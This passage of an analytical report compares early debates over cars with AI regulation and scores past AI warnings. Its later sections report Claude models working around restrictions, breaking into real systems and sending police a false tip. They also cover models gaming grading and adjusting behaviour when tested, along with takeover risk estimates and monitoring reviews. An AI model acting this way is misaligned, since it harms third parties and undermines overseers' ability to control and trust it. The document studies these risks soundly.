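Only one of the 15 predictions in the table named a harm that did not occur, while four blamed the wrong cause or culprit. A different selection would change these numbers. The people who made these mistakes tended to blame what they could see, such as the length of a horse, the shaking of a motorcycle or a reckless driver. They could not see how many extra trips people would make once driving became cheap. Soares is an exception, because he saw what a drunk man lost when he gave up his horse.

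Some rules outlasted the conditions that had justified them. In 1896 a policeman in Kent stopped a small Benz under rules written for heavy steam engines. Britain kept its 20 mph limit for 24 years after a Royal Commission recommended abolishing it. The red flag rule was an exception, despite its reputation, because Parliament dropped the national requirement in England after only 13 years.

### Independent experts

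Scientists with no commercial stake foresaw the danger of exhaust better than those who worked with the companies. Henderson, Hamilton and Aub saw that lead might poison people slowly, while Robert Kehoe found lead in ordinary people and took this as a sign that it was natural. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, use the term "Kehoe problem" for the tendency of a few experts to dominate a field. Kehoe's findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure to lead.

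Independent experts made mistakes too. The government's geologists were wrong about oil, and Henderson overestimated how much lead most people would breathe.

A wider comparison gives some support to trusting scientists. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur on 31 warnings, made between 1948 and 1971, about the health risks of technology. Mazur judged 18 of them valid. Warnings that came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agents or citizens' groups. Hyped warnings were as likely to be valid as others. But Mazur did not compare independent scientists with company ones, so his results are little evidence about the effect of commercial interests.

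### Failing to foresee and failing to act

A long delay can mean that nobody saw the harm, that nobody had a workable remedy, or that people had both and did nothing.

Smog was mainly a failure of foresight. California required exhaust controls about 15 years after Arie Haagen-Smit explained it. Crash protection was a failure of both foresight and action. Hoover's committees overlooked it, but Hugh DeHaven explained the principle in 1942, and carmakers had 26 years to act on it before federal standards made them.

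Drunk driving is harder to classify. For about twenty years after Soares's speech, courts had no good way to measure how drunk a driver was. Erik Widmark's blood test solved much of that problem in the 1920s, but Britain didn't set a legal limit for another forty years.

Officials failed to act on leaded gasoline, even though sales had already stopped and chemists knew of other ways to prevent engine knock. The Surgeon General could not ban the fuel, but he could have kept pressing for the long-term study that his own experts wanted.

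The vote in Cincinnati doesn't fit this division easily. Voters rejected speed governors by more than six to one, even though they had heard that the devices might save their children. They may have thought that the devices would not work, or that the added safety was not worth slower travel.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Opponents of precautionary rules often argue that governments acting on early warnings will waste effort on nonexistent dangers. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

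Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list how they classified every case. Their list adds up as follows:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm on which no government acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

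The four false positives were a maize disease that did less damage than expected in 1971, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving irradiated food, and swine flu. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. False alarms can therefore do serious harm, as the oil scare probably did.

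Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but that is not the share of all warnings that turn out to be false, because the researchers started from alleged false alarms. They also excluded alarms that governments ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no such link, so this was a false alarm by the definition applied to predictions about cars. If all 11 ignored alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, making 35% false. That is an upper estimate, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Mazur's share of false alarms was 42%.

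Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study classified many risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risks of dioxin were real. With such loose criteria, some of the 28 risks classified as real could be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they remain confident that false positives are few. Their study does refute the critics who presented all 88 cases as established mistakes. It gives much weaker support to the conclusion that governments have little to fear from false alarms, because the largest group of cases is still undecided.

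### How researchers choose their cases

The European Environment Agency's reports are biased in the opposite direction. All 14 case studies in the first report concern hazards that governments had once treated as harmless. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms but found none suitable. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote about the gases that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. Such authors know their subject well but are unlikely to conclude that officials were right to ignore the warning.

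Maynard, reviewing the first report in *Late lessons from early warnings*, agreed that officials should clearly have paid more attention to the warnings in some cases but found other cases less clear. The European Environment Agency's second report, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added a case on leaded petrol and a chapter by Hansen and Tickner on false alarms. Both reports help show what happens when governments ignore a correct warning, but they can't show how often a new warning is correct, because the editors mostly chose hazards after the harm was known.

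The choice of cases can matter a great deal, as research on whether Europe or the United States regulates more cautiously shows. Studies of prominent cases had suggested that the two swapped places around 1990, with Europe becoming the more cautious. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) instead examined 100 risks drawn at random from a list of 2,878, and found only a modest shift towards greater relative caution in Europe. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that only 5% of the sample showed the full swap.

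### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling).

Dependence on cars fits this description best. In the 1920s, cities could have kept more of their other transport, but hardly anyone saw the need. Once people had built homes, shops and offices around the car, reducing that dependence meant rebuilding much of the city.

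Leaded gasoline fits the dilemma less well. It was still easy to control in 1925, and Henderson and Hamilton already knew enough to make a serious case against it. They lost because they could not prove their case and the companies did not have to prove that leaded gasoline was safe. The Holland Tunnel shows that people can sometimes avoid the dilemma by paying for experiments before they build.

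Crash protection shows that late control can also work. By 1966 carmaking was one of the largest American industries, yet within two years a federal law was changing the design of new cars. Safer models then spread as old ones wore out, whereas a suburb may last for a century. This difference fits Collingridge's advice to choose technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct.

He also advised keeping several options open. Hamilton's question about substitutes for lead followed the same reasoning, and Hansen and Tickner found that the false alarm over irradiated food had little effect on consumers because better hygiene could serve the same purpose. Collingridge also warned of a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which companies build for a high forecast of demand and customers then use the extra supply, so the forecast comes true. The same can happen with roads, since new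 roads attract new traffic.

Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence. Cincinnati's referendum was democratic, but many of the people cars were killing were children, who couldn't vote.

### How far eight debates can go

Even if a pattern held in all eight debates about cars, and those eight were a random sample of all debates about new technologies, the pattern could still fail in about three out of ten such debates, at the usual 95% confidence level.

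As evidence about technology in general, the eight cases are closer to one case than to eight. All of them concern road vehicles, nearly all took place in Britain or the United States, and some involve the same speakers. They also were not picked at random. They left good records because people cared enough to argue in public, so dangers that nobody discussed are easy to overlook.

One case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Leaded petrol shows that early warnings about technology are not always hysterical, and the oil scare shows that they don't always come true. Neither case shows how often warnings are right.

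## How the history of the car is used in arguments about AI

Opponents of early AI rules often cite Britain's Red Flag Act, while supporters more often cite seat belts and crash standards. Each side leaves out parts of the history that would support the other's case.

### The red flag

Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, wrote in DC Journal that the arrival of cars caused so much fear that Britain passed the Act in 1865. But there were no petrol cars in 1865, and the Act's promoters wanted more steam engines on the roads. Kelly asked whether politicians were now "red flagging" AI and helping authoritarian rivals. His undated column is probably from 2023, because it mentions a recent voluntary agreement between the American government and AI companies.

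*Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, makes a similar argument. It says that late nineteenth-century rules in both Europe and the United States made a man with a red flag walk ahead of the motor car. England dropped its national flag rule in 1878, ten years before the first petrol car ran in Britain. Vermont did pass a flag law in 1894, but no car reached the state until 1898. Another AEI post quotes the 1865 Act correctly but illustrates it with a drawing of a flagman and an early car. Emilio Kyprianou, writing for the Open University's law school, cites the Act to argue against strict rules for self-driving cars and says it was an attempt to hinder the automobile.

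A law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), is more careful. It compares the Act with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the models' risks and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The note accepts that the fears of 1865 were legitimate and concerned heavy engines. But it calls the 1865 Act's speed limits the world's first numerical ones, although the 1861 Act had already set limits of 10 and 5 mph, and it dates the end of the flag requirement to 1896. It also repeats the claim that Britain lost its lead in cars because of a "three-decade delay". For most of those three decades there was no car industry to delay, and British manufacturers probably lost only a few years of practice because of the law.

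The note's argument about definitions is stronger. The old law treated a light car like a fourteen-ton engine, which is why a Kent motorist's offences in 1896 included driving a small Benz without a crew of three. SB 1047 also relied on a technical definition, covering models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

Critics disagreed about how this definition would fail. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) warned that such thresholds would soon catch many more models than legislators intended. The note argued that falling costs and better training methods would let dangerous models fall below the threshold. So far the second worry looks better founded. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than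 10²⁶ calculations to train. The bill's original threshold would have missed them, whereas the Red Flag Act restricted too much.

The 1861 Act gave the Home Secretary discretion, which he used to keep engines off the roads by day in several districts. The industry's supporters replaced that flexibility with the fixed rules of 1865. Flexible rules are still the usual advice, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027.

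### Waiting for experience

Legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier argue for waiting before legislating on AI, though they don't mention cars. They say businesses organise themselves around a new law, so its mistakes outlast the technology it was written for. They would mostly leave AI to the courts, which can apply existing rules on negligence and defective products. If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want laws that expire unless someone shows that they work.

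Britain's 20 mph speed limit supports the argument that bad laws last. It gives less support to the proposed remedy of expiry dates, because the 1903 Act that set the limit had an expiry date and ministers renewed the Act every year.

Relying on the courts has a mixed record too. In the early twentieth century, American juries usually made the car owner pay for an accident, yet deaths kept rising. Courts may have prevented some deaths, but they could do little about slow harms. A child with lead in their blood could hardly have proved which company's petrol the lead came from, or that it had lowered their IQ.

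Dickinson and Frazier also think policymakers are "far more likely to err by acting rashly" than by waiting too long. The car debates are evidence against this. Britain took 64 years to adopt an alcohol limit after an MP warned about drunk drivers, and the United States took 71 years to ban leaded petrol for road vehicles. These cases can't show what is true of technology in general, but anyone who cites the Red Flag Act should also consider these delays.

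### Seat belts and leaded petrol

Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) uses Ralph Nader's fight with General Motors to argue that regulation, rather than the market, makes products safe. The argument is broadly right about crash protection, which most carmakers were slow to adopt before the 1966 safety law.

The post also says that Sweden required front seat belts in new cars in 1959. That seems to confuse a law with a company's decision. Volvo began fitting a three-point belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin that year, and Sweden began requiring front belts about a decade later. The example therefore partly supports the view that the market can make cars safer, although other carmakers were slow to follow.

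The 1966 law is good evidence for regulation but does little to support regulating early, because Congress passed it about seventy years after the first American cars, when researchers had already studied thousands of crashes. Someone who wants to wait before regulating AI could cite the same law as a success, though an opponent could reply that many people died during the wait.

Leaded petrol is a better precedent for acting early because Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton identified the danger while it was still easy to avoid.

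The Surgeon General's own experts, though, found no good grounds for a ban, so it is too simple to say that industry overruled the scientists. For AI, the case is a warning against treating a short study that finds no harm as proof of safety.

In February 2026, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith made a broader comparison while answering three US senators' questions about self-driving cars. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) called the age of the car "an enormous social experiment". If so, people ran it badly, because nobody estimated how far Americans drove until 1923, and Britain had no national count of road deaths until 1926.

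### Where the comparison breaks

Car crashes killed people a few at a time, so governments could count the deaths, try a rule and count again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody could learn this way from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They expect it to pursue goals its makers never intended and to kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. A good safety record would then offer little reassurance, because even if the chance of such a disaster were 1% a year, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time.

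A car also has no goals that could conflict with its driver's. In August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power outside human control. The closest equivalent on Victorian roads was a bolting horse, which couldn't plan its escape or copy itself.

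Cars also could not design better cars. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build more capable successors. Americans had thirty years to adjust as the number of cars grew from thousands to tens of millions. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, legislators may have much less time.

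Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with much of this. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to learn from accidents. They would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to prevent speculative catastrophes.

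Many AI harms so far have been gradual and countable. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* links AI in American cars to at least 25 confirmed deaths, though that total is several years old. Investigators could examine these crashes one by one, as they do other crashes.

This is a good reason to collect accident data and base rules on it. But it isn't an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, because a disaster that can happen only once won't appear in the data beforehand. Accident data can also miss gradual harms, as it missed the damage from lead for decades.

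The Holland Tunnel is one case where people acted before the harm occurred. Henderson's experiments worked because a small dose of carbon monoxide showed what a larger one would do. Whether the same method could work for AI depends largely on whether tests of today's models can predict the behavior of much more capable ones.

### Speed limits in 1903 and 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help plan a slowdown in AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring such a slowdown using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

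A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its *perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

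*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

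Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss misses what models learn later from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward them for doing tasks well. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

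A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), explains that a company could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to behave in ways people don't want.

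Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but the second divides it into 30% more tokens. If the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, the second has a loss of 0.90 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.69, and seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

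In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) calls the proposal a speed limit, as do several other commentators. None of them mentions the British quarrel of 1903, so the comparison with it is this report's own.

In 1903 the Earl of Camperdown wanted a numerical speed limit because magistrates could not easily judge whether a driver had been reckless. Pachocki wants a number for a similar reason, which is that companies can't easily agree on when a model is too dangerous. Lord Balfour of Burleigh objected that the police would watch for speeding where it was easy to catch and neglect more dangerous driving elsewhere, and Kaplan has much the same worry about reinforcement learning.

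Speed is a better measure of a car's danger than perplexity is of an AI model's. A mile an hour means the same for every car, and a faster car takes longer to stop and hits harder. Perplexity is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to the harm it will cause. A limit on perplexity is closer to Lord Kelvin's failed proposal to limit engine power than to a speed limit, because it restricts what the machine can do rather than how people use it.

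Kaplan's point about gaming also resembles John Burns's objection in 1908 that drivers could tamper with speed governors. Tampering with a governor was easier to detect than gaming a loss figure, since a policeman could see a car going too fast. Outsiders would have to test a model to find out whether a company had made its loss look worse.

Even if companies obeyed a limit, it might not slow AI very much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best ones overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

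The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The same was true in 1903, when William Burdett-Coutts argued that Parliament could have both a fixed speed limit and a law against reckless driving. Pachocki wants to use "other measurements" besides perplexity. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a powerful new model for AI research. That would avoid the problem of measuring capability, but outsiders would need to know what a company's researchers were doing.

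Enforcement is the biggest difference from 1903. Parliament made motorists carry number plates in return for a higher speed limit, and it had police, courts and fines to enforce the bargain. Altman and Brockman offer a similar one, with more safeguards in return for more capable models, but nobody yet has the power to enforce it. Kaplan has suggested putting independent auditors inside the companies to check the figures.

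## Scoring early warnings about AI by the same test

Two well-known warnings about AI, on fake text and on hacking, are old enough to score with the same verdicts used for the car debates. Two others, on biological weapons and loss of human control, are still unresolved, though there is some evidence on both.

### GPT-2 and fake text

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose paragraphs could pass at a glance for a person's work. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and mass-produce abuse on social media.

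Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating or wanted publicity. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg joked that his lab had made an amazing breakthrough in language but had scrapped it in case it fell into the wrong hands. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a serious case for release, without claiming to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop by arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

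In May OpenAI switched to releasing the model in stages. The first version was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. In August OpenAI said it could still change its plan to release the largest version if people abused the second-largest or if one of its research partners found something worrying. It published the full model that November.

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious use of GPT-2 by August, but its partners had also found the model's writing very hard to detect. If investigators can't recognise machine-written text, they will miss much of the abuse.

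No flood of fake text followed the full release of GPT-2, so the warning was a *false alarm* about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's caution is unlikely to have prevented one, because five other groups had already replicated the full model, and anyone could download the original from November.

If we read OpenAI's warning as being about language models in general, it was *premature*. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories because it had been swamped with machine-written ones. That May NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 sites written mostly by AI, and by the end of 2024 it had counted more than 1,000. It is much less clear how far such text has changed what people believe, and OpenAI never said how much harm it expected.

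Staged release still has supporters, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), but it works only while the developer keeps control of the model. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model 12 days later.

### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

In 2018, Miles Brundage and colleagues forecast in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would automate much of the skilled work in hacking, so more people could attack more targets. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods.

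*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning on 3 November 2026 from the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. AI was helping companies find and fix huge numbers of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements cover slightly different things, so both could be right, but the rise had apparently been under way for about two months when the agency announced it.

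The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. The attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent.

This is only mildly reassuring, because the forecasters had mostly expected old attacks on a larger scale. Fatal collisions, too, were an old danger that cars made far more common.

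The forecasts were right about the harm and its cause, but their timing and scale are harder to judge. The NCSC's two-year forecast period ended in January 2026, eight months before the rise it described, though there had been earlier cases. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. An independent count would be better evidence, because "marked" does not specify an amount and the agency that made the forecast also reported the result.

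A later NCSC forecast, *Cyber chief*, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That gives a deadline of late 2028, but a scorer would also need to know whether an attack counts if AI only wrote the email that fooled an employee.

### Novices and biological weapons

In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks by supplying the knowledge they lacked.

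Researchers tested part of this mechanism two years later in a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Some could use only the internet, and others could also use leading AI models with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without an instructor on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

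So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may still have been right about AI's relative effect. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which falls within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

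The trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and split the project into separate tasks. But it used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released far more capable ones, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

Anthropic has been more cautious than one would expect from the trial alone. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, which concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons.

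These are a company's judgements of its own products, and they don't measure harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also changed the higher threshold, so anyone comparing the company's decisions over time has to check which definition applied.

Amodei's warning has not yet been proved right or wrong. If no attack comes, Anthropic could say that safeguards prevented it, and could at least name measures taken before the harm was predicted to occur. Models that anyone can download provide a partial test of that claim, because users can remove their safeguards.

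### Loss of human control

Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested this might happen if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere and the goal they gave it is not the one they wanted. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro added that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off.

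For decades there was little to test these arguments against. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round a fee to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

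Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In the headline case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told Philadelphia police on 18 July that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so a badly written rule was partly to blame.

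Models did worse things in hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude broke into real systems. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had misconfigured the test. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. But Anthropic also found that the models kept to the exercise, never tried to hide their actions, and sometimes tried to stop.

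These incidents fit Wiener's argument, since the models pursued an assigned goal in ways that people didn't want. They give little support to Omohundro's, because the models weren't gathering power for later or resisting a shutdown.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their training or safeguards. That reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become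 more capable.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. They had worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

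That month Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a much starker warning. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with nobody able to stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

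An OpenAI board member puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a one-in-three chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Together, these estimates imply that an AI that powerful would have about a 30% chance of actually taking over.

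The early arguments were right that capable systems would sometimes pursue goals in unwanted ways. The claim that such systems would take over is much larger, and we can't yet judge whether it was right.

### Judging a warning before the outcome

The car debates suggest checking whether an unresolved warning gives a mechanism, a rate, a date and a result that would count against it.

| Warning | Mechanism | Rate | Date | What would count against it |
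|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Cheap, convincing fake text | None | None | Little abuse after full release |
| NCSC, 2024 | AI improves existing attacks | None | Two years | No rise in attacks by January 2026 |
| Amodei, 2023 | AI supplies knowledge that novices lack | None | Two to three years | A large trial of current models that finds no benefit |
| Christiano, 2026 | Training rewards models for gaming the grading | About 10% in the next year | Three years | More capable models that stop gaming their training |

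Most entries in the last column are a scorer's suggestions, since the people who gave the warnings seldom said what would change their minds. OpenAI came closest in August 2019, when it described what would delay the release but not what would show that its fears were mistaken.

A warning can pass all four tests and still be wrong. The American geologists of 1922 named a mechanism, a quantity of oil and a date, all of which anyone could check later, but their warning was a false alarm. Ernest Soares gave only a mechanism when he warned about drunk drivers in 1903, and he was right. The tests show only whether a warning can be checked, so a vague one deserves further questions before anyone dismisses it.

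A warning's mechanism matters most, because researchers can often test it on a small scale before the harm occurs, as Yandell Henderson did with carbon monoxide. For AI, real incidents have confirmed the mechanism for hacking, but the only large trial on biology was too small to be conclusive. Researchers have seen models work around restrictions, but have not seen them take the further steps that would lead to a takeover.

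Christiano's percentage makes his warning clearer but will not make it easy to refute. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of a takeover is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After a year without one, they should still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of being right, and after three years, 42%. Forecasters who expect a catastrophe could help by also predicting smaller events that should come first, such as a model copying itself to an outside server without permission.

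### Quiet years and growing use

If a technology has caused no disasters in *N* uses, the true rate per use could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. That is reassuring if use stays level. But if use has been multiplying by *g* every year, next year's use will be *g* − 1 times all use so far, and the expected number of disasters next year could still be as high as about 3(*g* − 1).

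| Yearly growth in use | Next year's use, compared with all use so far | Disasters a clean record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Half as much | 1.5 |
| 2 times | The same | 3 |
| 5 times | 4 times as much | 12 |
| 10 times | 9 times as much | 27 |

This assumes that each use stays equally risky. But a company may replace an AI model within months, which means that much of the safety record comes from older, weaker models.

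Another weakness of clean test results is that models can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to suit the evaluator, according to a lecture by Christiano reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Anthropic says one limit of its own risk assessment is that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

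None of this makes a disaster likely. A clean record is equally consistent with a harmless technology and a dangerous one, so people need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Counting incidents

In 1903 the Home Office refused Lord Lamington's request for accident figures because they would be laborious to collect and incomplete. AI companies can't give the first reason, since they keep records of what their models do. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. The review found the four known break-ins and nothing else as serious, though a model may be a poor judge of another version of itself.

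Lamington's second difficulty remains, because outsiders mostly learn what companies choose to look for and disclose. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

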